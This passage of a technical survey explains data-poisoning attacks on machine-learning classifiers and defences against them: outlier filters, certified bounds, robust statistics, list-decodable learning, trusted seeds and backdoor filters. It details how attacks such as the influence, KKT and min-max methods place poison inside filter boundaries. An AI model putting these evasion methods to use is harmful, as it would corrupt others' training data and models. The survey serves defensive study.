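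This works less well with many features. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe the minimum covariance determinant, a robust method that estimates what normal data looks like from the most compact subset of the data. It works best with more than five data points per feature, and they recommend other methods above about 20 features. Image and text datasets often have thousands of features, sometimes more than they have examples. Koh and colleagues add that the error of many traditional robust estimators grows with the square root of the number of features.

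### How far poison can move a centre

For the sphere filter, which rejects points too far from the class average, a short calculation gives the size of both effects. Suppose a class has $n$ clean points centred on 0, and the attacker adds $en$ poisoned points, all at the same place at distance $D$ from the true centre. The estimated centre is then at

$$m=\frac{n\cdot 0+en\cdot D}{n+en}=\frac{eD}{1+e}.$$

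The poison lies $D-m=D/(1+e)$ from this estimated centre. If the filter accepts everything within a radius $r$, the poison survives as long as

$$D<(1+e)\,r.$$

At that limit the centre has moved by $er$ towards the poison. A legitimate point directly opposite the poison, at distance $x$ from the true centre, is now $x+er$ from the estimated centre, so the filter rejects it if $x>(1-e)r$. In the poison's direction, the filter now accepts points up to $(1+e)r$ from the true centre.

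The table gives values for 5 and 30 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. The last two rows are false alarm rates for normally distributed data, where every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the radius is set so that few clean points fall outside the honest boundary. With one feature, the radius is 3. With 1,000 independent features, it is about 33.7, three standard deviations above the typical distance of 31.6.

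| | No poison | $e=0.05$ | $e=0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination rate | 0% | 4.8% | 23% |
| Furthest surviving poison | – | $1.05r$ | $1.30r$ |
| Movement of the centre | 0 | $0.05r$ | $0.30r$ |
| Opposite legitimate points rejected beyond | $r$ | $0.95r$ | $0.70r$ |
| False alarm rate, 1 feature | 0.27% | 0.30% | 1.8% |
| False alarm rate, 1,000 features | about 0.1% | about 0.2% | about 23% |

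At $e=0.05$ the poison has very little effect. At $e=0.30$ the filter with 1,000 features discards nearly a quarter of the legitimate data and none of the poison. The damage is much worse than with one feature because, in high dimensions, almost all legitimate points lie at about the same distance from the centre, just inside the boundary. Moving the centre in any direction increases that distance for nearly all of them, not only for those on the far side.

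The relevant $e$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean points within the poisoned class. If an attacker adds 30 points per 100 clean ones, all in one of two equal classes, then $e=0.60$ in that class. The poison can then lie as far out as $1.6r$, and the filter rejects legitimate points on the opposite side beyond $0.4r$.

The limit $(1+e)r$ also assumes that all the poison must survive the filter. Points the attacker is willing to lose can be much further from the centre, and they still move it before the filter discards them. Koh and colleagues did not study attacks meant to make the filter throw out useful clean data, and they note that this omission favours the defender.

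Replacing the mean with the median limits how far poison can move the center. With one feature and $e=0.30$, poison at any distance moves the median by at most 0.39 standard deviations, while poison that survives the filter can move the mean by 0.9. At $e=0.05$, the figures are 0.06 and 0.15.

### Fixed and data-dependent filters

Steinhardt and colleagues measured how much the moving boundary matters by comparing two versions of a filter that combines the sphere and slab rules. The *fixed* version used the true class centroids, so its feasible set $\mathcal F$ (the points it would accept) did not depend on the poison. The *data-dependent* version estimated the centroids from the contaminated data. In both cases the model was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary, and the attacker knew the clean data and the defender's method.

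Trying out a few attacks can't show that a filter is safe, since somebody may think of a better one. So Steinhardt and colleagues computed an upper limit on the damage from any attack on a fixed filter. For any model $\theta$, let

$$U(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;e\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $\mathcal D_c$ is the clean data, $n$ its size and $\ell$ the loss. The sum is the average loss on clean data. The other term is the most that the poison could add if the attacker put every poisoned point at the worst place the filter allows. The defender trains by minimising the total loss, so the trained model does at least as well on that total as $\theta$ does. The total also includes the loss on the clean data, which can't be larger than the whole. Every $U(\theta)$ is therefore a valid limit, and the defender wants the lowest one.

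To find the lowest $U(\theta)$, the procedure alternates between two steps. It finds the accepted point that the current model fits worst, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on the clean data and that point together, keeping the lowest $U(\theta)$ it reaches. The points it collects also form an actual attack, and the damage from that attack is a lower limit on what the best attack could do. When the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), this lower limit and the upper limit given by $U(\theta)$ converge. On the image datasets, they nearly met.

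The limit is approximate because it assumes that clean outliers matter little and that clean training loss is close to test loss. The problem is harder for the data-dependent filter because the poisoned points change $\mathcal F$, and the proof that the limits converge no longer applies. Steinhardt and colleagues showed that four distinct poisoned points are enough for the worst case in their bound, and they solved that smaller problem numerically.

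Here are the test errors for three datasets. Dogfish has 1,800 photos of dogs and fish, each represented by 2,048 features from a neural network. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews, each represented by the number of times it uses each of 89,527 words.

| Dataset | Poison per 100 clean points | Error without poison | Highest error found, true centroids | Certified limit, true centroids | Error reached, estimated centroids |
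|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (digits) | 30 | 1% | 4% | 7% | 40% |
| Dogfish (photos) | 30 | 1% | 4% | 10% | 22% |
| IMDB (reviews) | 3 | 12% | 23% | – | – |

On the digits and photos, the filter's success depended almost entirely on using the true centroids. Most of the damage on the digits came through the slab rule, which measures distance along the line between the two class centroids. The attack put almost all of its poison in one place, which moved that class's estimated centroid and rotated the line. The rotated slab then accepted poison far beyond the opposite class, well outside the boundary set by clean data, and the sphere rule alone could not stop it.

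On IMDB, three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones nearly doubled the error, even though the filter's centroids were correct and the attacker could not change them. The attack therefore did not work by moving the filter's boundary, and a better reference could not have prevented it.

### Poison that fits inside the boundary

Three percent of the data can do this much harm partly because of the loss function. Koh and colleagues point out that if a defender could train a model to minimise the number of training examples it gets wrong, 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones could raise the training error by only about 3 percentage points. Minimising that number directly is usually too hard, so SVMs minimise a smoother substitute that has no upper limit. A single badly fitted point can then outweigh many ordinary ones, and the filter's boundary limits how badly an accepted point can fit.

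The attacker has more room to shift the data inside the boundary as the number of features grows. Suppose a sphere filter is placed at the true centre, and the attacker puts 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones at its edge, all in the same chosen direction. The average of the surviving data moves by $0.03r/1.03$, which is 0.09 standard deviations with one feature and $r=3$, and 0.98 with 1,000 features and $r=33.7$. The filter needs the larger radius to keep ordinary points, but the attacker can use all of it to shift a single feature.

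Koh and colleagues tested how far attackers could exploit this leeway while evading five filters: sphere, slab, loss, SVD and distance to the fifth nearest neighbour. Each filter was trained on the contaminated data and discarded 5% of each class. The attackers could add at most 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. Older attacks had not accounted for filters, and all those tested failed against them. Koh and colleagues' new attacks combined two ideas.

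An attacker can deliberately cause masking by putting the poison in very few places. Poisoned points that sit together are each other's nearest neighbours, they have more influence on the main directions that the SVD filter computes, and the model tends to fit them more closely, which lowers their loss. Koh and colleagues proved that concentrating the poison doesn't have to weaken the attack. If the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex (it has no dents or holes), an attacker who can produce a two-class SVM with many different poisoned points can also produce it with two distinct ones, one per class, repeated as often as needed.

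Concentrating the poison does not get it past the sphere and slab filters, because 3% of the data can barely move a class average. The three attacks instead search for the most harmful positions inside the filter's boundary. The *influence* attack moves the poisoned points step by step in whichever direction raises the test error. The *KKT* attack, named after a set of mathematical conditions for an optimum, first chooses a bad model and then looks for points the filter accepts that would lead the defender to train that model. The *min-max* attack adds accepted points that the current model fits badly but a chosen bad model fits well.

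The table shows the test error with 3 poisoned points per 100 clean ones. Each figure is for whichever of the five filters limited the damage most. Enron is a collection of 4,137 emails for training spam filters.

| Dataset | Error without poison | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 3% | 21% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 12% | too slow to run | 27.8% | 29.2% |
| Dogfish | 1% | 8% | – | – |
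| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | almost unchanged | – | – |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | – | – | 13.7% |

With only 1 poisoned point per 100, the influence attack raised the error to 13% on Enron and 5% on Dogfish.

The sphere filter was essential, because without it the attacker could place points anywhere. The slab filter lowered the error by a few percentage points, and so did the loss filter on Enron. Leaving out the SVD and nearest-neighbour filters would have made no difference to the influence attack. Koh and colleagues also tried stronger regularisation as a defence, penalising large model weights to limit the influence of any one example. Under the sphere filter, this generally increased the error, because the penalised model couldn't fit both the poison and the clean data well.

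These are close to worst-case results, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training method. When the defender used a different loss function or a quicker training method than the attacker expected, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter reduced the damage considerably. The poisoned points also only had to pass automated checks. A poisoned email was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical text, so a person reading the data might have noticed it, though few defenders can read everything they train on.

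Koh and colleagues also compared two versions of the influence attack to separate the effect of poison inside the boundary from that of poison that moves it. In the first, the attacker planned against the honest boundary throughout. In the second, the attacker updated the plan as the poison moved the boundary. On Enron, with 3 poisoned points per 100, the first version reached 18.3% error and the second 21%, so about 15 of the 18 percentage points of added error came from an attack that did not rely on moving the boundary. On the digits, with 30 per 100, the pattern reversed. The first version raised the error by 1.1 points and the second by 7.5, while the attack by Steinhardt and colleagues, which was designed to move the centroids, raised it by 39.

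If the trusted reference is clean, the poison can't move the filter's boundary by shifting the centre, rotating the slab or providing its own neighbours. This helps a great deal when there is enough poison to move the estimates, as on the digits. It helps much less on Enron or IMDB at 3%, because most of the damage there comes from points that a filter with a perfect reference would also accept. To stop those points, the defender needs either a different way of training or a tighter boundary, which also discards legitimate data.

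Koh and colleagues doubt that a more sophisticated detector would solve the problem, even though distance to an average is a crude measure of whether an example is realistic. They argue that even if a detector knew the exact distribution of the legitimate data, an attacker could use plausible-looking points to substantially skew the averages of many ordinary distributions, including the normal distribution in high dimensions.

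### Datasets that leave little room

Filters can still work. With true centroids, the certified limits for the digits and photos apply to every possible attack, not only the ones Steinhardt and colleagues tried. At low contamination, the digits are safe even with estimated centroids. A defender with data like the digits doesn't need a trusted reference against small attacks of this kind, and can expect one to work well against large ones.

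The likely reason is how far apart the classes are relative to the size of the boundary. Images of 1s and 7s form two well-separated groups. To do harm, a poisoned "7" has to lie towards the 1s or beyond them, and the filter rejects points there. In the IMDB data, the class centroids are close together compared with the spread of the reviews, most of which comes from irrelevant words. A poisoned review labelled "positive" can therefore lie well inside the boundary for positive reviews and still pull the model in the wrong direction. Koh and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation and say that what makes a dataset attackable is an open question. The number of features can't be the whole explanation, since Dogfish has more features than images and still held up fairly well.

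The certificates are also limited in scope. They cover average error, so they provide almost no information about targeted attacks. MNIST-1-7 has 2,163 test images, and an attack that changed the model's answer on one of them would raise the error by 0.05 percentage points, far below the certified limit of 7%. The mathematics requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks trained from scratch. Computing the limit also requires the clean data, which a defender with a poisoned dataset doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues intended the calculation for the design stage, when a defender can test a filter on similar public datasets. The defender must then judge whether their own data are similar enough for the results to apply.

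## When a trusted sample is needed

The digits experiment by Steinhardt and colleagues showed how much a filter can lose by estimating the class averages from contaminated data. A better estimate can avoid part of that loss. But some contaminated datasets don't contain the information the filter needs, so no estimation method can recover it.

### The identification argument

Suppose a dataset consists of two equally large groups of points, one centred on 0 and the other on 6, and an attacker supplied one of them. The argument that no filter can tell which one has three premises:

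1. The filter's only input is the points themselves, with no record of where each came from.
2. The same dataset could have arisen with the roles exchanged. The legitimate points may lie around 0 and the poison around 6, or the other way round.
3. A filter with no other information treats identical datasets identically.

So the filter gets at least one of the two cases wrong. If it always removes the group around 6, it works perfectly when that group is the poison, but when that group is the legitimate data, it discards all of it and keeps all the poison, which completely reverses the detector. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses the same symmetry to explain why accurate estimation seems impossible once half the data is bad.

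In practice, points often come with a timestamp, an account name or a web address, which can be used to divide the data into sources. The voting filter of Cretu and colleagues used time in this way. But the defender still has to decide which sources to trust, and an attacker who controls half the accounts can recreate the symmetry among accounts.

Randomising doesn't help either. A filter that decides by a fair coin toss fails half the time in both cases, and biasing the coin makes it fail less often in one case but more often in the other. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of this argument to classifiers, using a corrupted dataset that fits many different truths equally well. When an attacker corrupts a share $\eta$ of the data this way, even a randomised learner has an average error of about $1.5\eta$, or 15% at 10% corruption.

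The remaining premise, that the legitimate and poisoned groups could exchange roles, is the one a defender can most easily rule out. If the attacker controls at most 10% of the data and the two groups split it 95 to 5, the large group can't be the poison. If legitimate values always lie between −3 and 3, the group around 6 is poison whatever its size. Knowing the shape of the legitimate data can also identify the poisoned group, unless the attacker copies that shape.

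All of this is outside information, and so is a trusted seed. The argument shows that a filter needs some outside information, but not that it needs a seed. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) builds a detection test from some clean data, but leaves open whether any class of attacks provably requires clean data to detect.

### Why one half is the limit

The most common way to rule out the exchange is to assume that legitimate points are in the majority. This assumption is enough for the median, whose breakdown value (also called its *breakdown point*) is about one half. No estimate of a centre can have a higher breakdown value if it is *translation equivariant*, meaning that adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. Most people would want this property, since converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin should not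 change which temperature is the centre.

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and groups*, prove the limit in a general form, and the proof is again an exchange of roles. Adapting one of their examples, take the six measurements 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3, and let an attacker replace three of them. One attack adds a large number $\lambda$ to three values, and another subtracts it:

$$A = (1.5,\; 1.8,\; 1.3,\; 1.5+\lambda,\; 1.8+\lambda,\; 1.3+\lambda)$$

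$$B = (1.5-\lambda,\; 1.8-\lambda,\; 1.3-\lambda,\; 1.5,\; 1.8,\; 1.3)$$

Adding $\lambda$ to every value in $B$ gives $A$, so an equivariant estimate is exactly $\lambda$ higher on $A$ than on $B$. On at least one of them, the estimate therefore differs from its original value by at least $\lambda/2$, and the attacker can make $\lambda$ as large as they like. For $n$ points, the highest possible breakdown point is $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, a limit known since Donoho's work in 1982, according to *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

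Giving up equivariance removes the limit. An estimator that always returns 0 never breaks down, but it is useless. Davies and Gather mention a more sensible option, which is to restrict the estimate to a range known in advance to contain the centre. The breakdown point is then 1. Poisoned data can still move the estimate to the wrong end of the range, so the restriction only helps much when the range is narrow.

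Davies and Gather also observe that a pattern can sometimes be visible even when most of the data doesn't follow it. For example, a few points close to a straight line may stand out when the other 99% of the data is random noise. This helps less against data poisoning, because an attacker who supplies 99% of the data has no reason to supply noise and could add a second line.

### What robust statistics guarantees below one half

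Below one half, an attacker can no longer exchange the two groups completely, but a partial exchange is still possible. Suppose that legitimate points with one feature follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, and that the contamination rate is $\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show that two different means can produce the same contaminated data:

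$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal N(\mu_1,1)+\varepsilon N_1 \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal N(\mu_2,1)+\varepsilon N_2,$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are two distributions of poison. At a contamination rate of 10%, this works for means up to 0.28 apart. The two normal curves then differ by one ninth of their area, which is just as much as the poison can fill in. Any estimate must be off by at least 0.14 in one of the two cases, and collecting more data makes no difference. The median meets this limit exactly, since 10% poison placed far out on one side moves it by 0.14.

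With many features, the best possible guarantee depends on what the defender can assume about the legitimate data. Diakonikolas and Kane let the attacker inspect the sample and replace any share $\varepsilon$ of it, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. The table gives the smallest error in the mean that any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor:

| Assumption about the legitimate data | Error in the mean | At $\varepsilon=1\%$, without the constant |
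|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 in every direction | $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation 1 in every direction, and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.02 |
| Standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | $0.1\sigma$ |

None of these errors grows with the number of features, but taking the median of each feature separately can give an error of about $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ with $d$ features, or 0.32 with 1,000 features and 1% poison.

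Some assumption is necessary. Diakonikolas and Kane describe distributions in which one value, equal to the mean, makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and no other value ever repeats. Without poison, the defender can find the mean by waiting for a value to occur twice. An attacker who can replace a share $\varepsilon$ of the data can remove every copy of that value, and with it all information about the mean.

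A short calculation shows where $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ comes from and how a filter can achieve it. If a share $\varepsilon$ of poison lies at distance $D$ from the legitimate mean in some direction, it moves the overall mean by $\varepsilon D$ and adds about $\varepsilon D^2$ to the variance in that direction. If the total variance is at most a small multiple of $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $D$ can't be much more than $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the mean has moved by at most about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. If the variance is larger than that in some direction, the legitimate data can't account for it, so the filter removes points far out in that direction and checks again.

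This guarantee covers only the mean. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that in high dimensions nobody can identify outliers one by one, even when together they move the mean a lot. A filter can therefore meet its error bound and still have a poor detection rate.

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the method from averages to trained models. Its algorithm, SEVER, applies the spectral filter to the *gradient* of the loss at each training point instead of to a network's features. The gradient describes how that point pulls on the model's parameters. SEVER then retrains the model on the remaining points and repeats both steps until the gradients vary little enough in every direction. Poisoned points can move the model far only if their gradients are large and point in a consistent direction, which adds variance in that direction.

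The guarantee has two main conditions. At every possible setting of the parameters, the gradients of the legitimate points must have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Their average must also lie within $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true average gradient, which requires enough data. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then finds parameters at which the slope of the true loss is at most

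$$\gamma + O(\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the precision of the training method and $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant. If the loss is convex and the allowed parameters lie within a radius $r$, the true loss is within $O\big((\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon+\gamma)\,r\big)$ of its minimum. For a neural network, the theorem only guarantees a nearly flat point of the loss, which is little comfort if that point contains a backdoor.

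SEVER did well on the Enron emails, where an unpoisoned model has an error of 3%. Diakonikolas and colleagues attacked it with poison generated by the methods of Koh and colleagues. With 1 poisoned email per 100 clean ones, SEVER's error was at most 7.3%, while the comparison methods had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. With 3 per 100, its worst error rose to 13.5%. The model at first classified some poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and SEVER could not detect them until it had removed others. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six troublesome attacks.

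In their regression tests, some detectors also appeared to be inverted even though no poisoned seed was involved. Most of the comparison methods did worse than no filter because they removed mainly legitimate points, which gave the remaining poison more weight.

These experiments used information that a real defender may not have. Diakonikolas and colleagues chose the regularisation strength using the clean data, and they based the number of points to remove on the true amount of poison. They also acknowledge that real data often vary a lot in a few directions, which weakens the variance condition.

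### When most of the data is bad

A large crowdsourced dataset may be mostly unreliable. Let $a$ be the share of good data and $1-a$ the contamination rate. Charikar and colleagues study what can still be learned when $a$ is below one half and the rest of the data can be anything. No algorithm can then guarantee the right answer, but one may be able to return a short list of candidates that includes it, which is called *list-decodable learning*. The list can be short because each serious candidate needs support from about a share $a$ of the data, and there is only room for about $1/a$ groups of that size.

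Suppose $a=0.2$ and there are 10,000 points. The 2,000 legitimate points have a standard deviation of 1 and are centred on 40. The attacker supplies the other 8,000 as four exact copies of the legitimate group, centred on 0, 20, 60 and 80. Any of the five groups could be the legitimate one, so a list that is certain to include its centre needs at least five entries.

Charikar and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can nearly match this in general. For a mean, the length $m$ of the list and the error of its best candidate satisfy

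$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{1}{(1-\eta)\,a} \right\rfloor, \qquad \text{error} \le O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/a)}{a\,\eta}}\right),$$

where $\eta$, at most one half, is a setting the defender chooses. With $a=0.2$, setting $\eta=0.1$ gives at most five candidates and $\eta=0.5$ at most ten. Without the hidden constant, the error limits are $10.7\sigma$ and $4.8\sigma$, so a longer list allows a tighter guarantee. These limits hold for any poison. In the example the groups are so far apart that the algorithm could simply return the five centres.

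Now suppose the defender verifies one legitimate point and its value is 40.7. It lies 0.7 from the candidate at 40 and more than 19 from every other candidate, so the defender chooses 40. A verified point would mislead the defender only if it lay at least 10 standard deviations from the mean of the legitimate data. By Chebyshev's inequality, this has at most a 1% chance of happening, even if the data are far from normal. Charikar and colleagues expect about $\log m$ verified points to be generally enough to choose among $m$ candidates. They call this combination of a large untrusted dataset and a few verified points the *semi-verified model*.

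So few trusted points suffice because they are only needed to choose between candidate descriptions of the legitimate data built from the untrusted data. With $a=0.2$, three points drawn at random from the untrusted data are all legitimate with probability $0.2^3$, or 1 in 125. Five hundred such triples include at least one that is entirely legitimate with a probability of 98%, but the defender can't tell which one it is without a verified sample.

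However, more verified points don't improve the result much. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that the error in semi-verified learning typically depends on $a$ and does not shrink as the number of clean samples grows. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) attributes this to the lists, whose candidates were already inaccurate. A defender with a larger seed may do better using it alone. With 1,000 features, the average of ten verified points has a typical error of about $10\sigma$, but with 44 points it falls to $4.8\sigma$, which equals the limit for ten candidates, ignoring that limit's constant. The untrusted data are most valuable when the defender has far fewer verified points than features.

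The attacker can also place a fake group right beside the real one. Charikar and colleagues note that an algorithm must then either merge the two or risk splitting the real group, and a few verified points won't separate them. This does little harm to an estimate of the mean, because the groups are close, but it could matter more to a classifier whose boundary runs nearby. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the general bound from Charikar and colleagues is so loose that even a model that ignores its input satisfies it. All these results assume that the verified points are clean, since poisoned ones can lead the algorithm to select a poisoned candidate.

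### A majority of the dataset can be a minority in one group

Another dataset of 10,000 points has 9,870 ordinary points, 30 from a rare but legitimate group, and 100 poisoned points that form a tight cluster of their own. Only 1% of the data is poisoned, but a filter that discards the smallest clusters first would remove the rare group before the poison. The identification argument applies to these two clusters on their own. If the cluster of 100 were legitimate and the cluster of 30 poisoned, the dataset would be the same, and 99.7% of it would be legitimate. Assuming that most of the dataset is legitimate therefore doesn't determine which of the two clusters is poisoned.

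The guarantees of robust statistics, like the certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues, cover only averages, so they offer little protection here. A model that misclassifies all 30 rare points but gets every other legitimate point right has an average error of 0.3%.

Small classes have the same problem. If a class contains 10% of the clean data and an attacker adds 5 poisoned points with that label for every 100 clean points in the dataset, poison makes up a third of the class. At 11 per 100, it is the majority of the class but only about 10% of the dataset. Diakonikolas and colleagues allowed for this in their spam tests by removing more points in each round than the overall amount of poison would require.

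Counting the examples in each class won't reveal such an attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) found that its clean training data already had a highly skewed label distribution, so an oversized class is not a sign of poison.

Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, propose a filter that needs no seed. It instead assumes that training on poisoned data does not improve a model's accuracy on clean data, and vice versa. The algorithm repeatedly trains on part of the data and keeps the points with the lowest loss, until it has a set whose points mostly predict one another. It sets this set aside and repeats the process on the rest, which should produce clusters that are each entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A model trained on each cluster then votes on the other clusters,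 weighted by its own cluster's size, and the filter keeps the clusters that win more than half the total weight. The filter reduced the attack's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 test settings.

The proof that the vote works assumes that most points are clean and that any clean cluster helps predict any other. A rare clean group with little in common with the rest would violate the second assumption, and the vote could remove it along with the poison.

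A trusted seed can help distinguish a rare legitimate group from poisoned points, but only if it includes points from that group. In the example above, a random seed of 50 legitimate points has a 14% chance of including at least one of the 30 rare points. The seed would need around 1,000 points to raise that chance to about 95%.

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a backdoor trigger is a feature that predicts a label, and that nothing distinguishes it from a natural feature without assumptions about the structure of the data. In one demonstration, they pasted hats onto cat photos in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other photos then made the trained model more likely to classify them as cats. The same dataset could have arisen without an attack, if photographers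 had put hats on their cats.

Another demonstration used unmodified training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photo is enough to make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". This supports a somewhat different point, because the dataset contains no poisoned points for a filter to find. The hat example is a better test of filtering, and a seed of verified cat photos could help there. If hats are much more common in the training photos of cats than in the verified ones, the excess is suspicious. The defender would need enough verified photos to measure the difference and a detector that can detect hats.

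The hats and tennis balls are only illustrations, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result formally. No detector can work against every backdoor without knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few different values. The paper adds that detection can still work in specific scenarios. Some learning problems may not need detection, since *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj, 2021) shows that certain natural problems don't allow a successful backdoor.

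Since every defence has to assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with feature $\phi$, when exactly $k$ training examples have that feature. A higher output means that the model favours the example's given label more clearly. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

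$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If $p$ examples are poisoned, the assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature that occurs in $p$ examples, when strength is measured with a fixed share of each feature's examples (usually half) in the training set. The reason is that a model trained without the poison does not respond to the trigger, while one trained with all of it does, so the output must rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added.

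To measure strength, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training example affected the models' output on every other example. Examples that share a strong feature support each other, so the filter searches for groups with the most mutual support. An exact search is impractical and would require knowing $p$, so the filter runs many approximate searches for groups of different sizes, scores each example by how often it appears in the resulting groups, and removes the 10% with the highest scores.

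The table shows accuracy on images that carry the trigger, for four of the eight attacks. Unpoisoned accuracy is about 86%, and low accuracy in the table means the backdoor still works.

| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Jin and colleagues | Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled, 1.5% poison | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Mislabeled, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
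| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, simpler version, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new filter is the only one that worked against all four. Spectral signatures did surprisingly poorly on mislabeled images, given that Tran and colleagues got good results with the method on the same dataset. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of it and used different attacks, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to spectral signatures.

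The assumption itself failed in another of the eight attacks, which also had 5% mislabeled poison. Half of the poisoned examples were already enough to teach the model the backdoor, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves solved the problem. But Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the failure using the true list of poisoned examples, which a defender would not have.

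A more basic difficulty is that the strongest feature may be legitimate. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make an even better trigger, so a defence has no reason to remove the weaker one instead. That is reasonable if the aim is to remove anything an attacker could exploit, but less so if it is to remove poison and keep legitimate data. Their example of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, where each additional photo quickly improves accuracy, and a defender may well want to keep those photos.

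The filter also takes a lot of computation and discards many legitimate images. When 1.5% of the images are poisoned and the filter removes 10% of the full set, at least 85% of the removed images are legitimate.

### Deciding whether to use a seed

A defender usually can't determine from the contaminated data alone which of the following conditions holds. They have to judge from what they know about how the data were collected and who could have added to them.

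| Condition | Is a trusted seed needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poison is a small minority in every class and group that matters, and the legitimate data have limited spread | No | Robust methods can limit the average error to about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ |
| Legitimate values have known limits and the poison lies outside them | No | A rule written in advance can replace the reference |
| The defender knows what kind of attack to expect and what trace it leaves | No | A filter designed for that trace can work |
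| Poison may make up half the data or more | Yes | The data can narrow the answer to about $1/a$ candidates, but not choose between them |
| A poisoned cluster may outnumber a rare legitimate group | Yes, with examples of that group | The two clusters could exchange roles even if most of the dataset is clean |
| The attacker uses a natural feature as a trigger and makes it more common | Yes, and large enough to measure how common the feature normally is | The feature is suspicious only because of its frequency |
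| Poison fits inside the boundary that clean data would give | Even a clean seed does not help | The filter would accept the poison with a perfect reference, as on IMDB |
| The seed contains no examples of a rare legitimate group | Even a clean seed does not help that group | The group looks as unusual as the poison |
| A natural feature already works as a trigger | Even a clean seed does not help | The dataset contains no poisoned points to remove |

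## How detectors use a trusted sample

Detectors can compare the rest of the data with a trusted seed in several ways. The simplest measure how far each point lies from the seed. Others add a point to the training data and check whether accuracy on the seed drops, or use the seed to train a separate model that scores the points. All of them rely on the seed being clean and can fail badly if it is contaminated.

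### Distance from the seed

Systems such as spam filters retrain regularly on newly collected data, and nobody can check all of it by hand. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, propose checking a small part of the data and using it to filter the rest:

1. Split the trusted data by label and fit a separate outlier detector to each class.
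2. Compute the anomaly score $q(x)$ of every trusted point. Set the threshold $t_y$ for label $y$ at a chosen percentile of that class's scores, such as the 99th.
3. Remove any untrusted point with label $y$ if $q(x) > t_y$.

With the threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter should discard about 1% of the legitimate points, as long as they resemble the seed. The defender doesn't have to guess the contamination rate, as they would with a fixed quota, because the filter removes few points when there is no poison and can remove many when there is a lot.

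Paudice and colleagues tried five scores. One is the distance from a point to its fifth nearest trusted point, and two faster versions compare each point with only 20 trusted points. A one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the trusted data. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of trusted points around a point with the density around its neighbours.

They tested the filter on a set of emails called Spambase and on handwritten 1s and 7s. The attacker added up to 20 poisoned points per 100 clean ones, a contamination rate of 17%. The table shows the classifier's test error at that level, with thresholds at the 99th percentile:

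| Dataset | No poison or filter | Poison, no filter | Fifth-neighbour distance | One-class SVM | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 11.1% |
| Digits | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% | 7.8% | 7.9% |

The distance filter undid nearly all the damage on the emails, but on the digits it left the error at almost twice the clean level. Some harmful points must have got through, because discarding legitimate digits can't explain much of that increase. When there was no poison, the same filter raised the error only to 3.9%.

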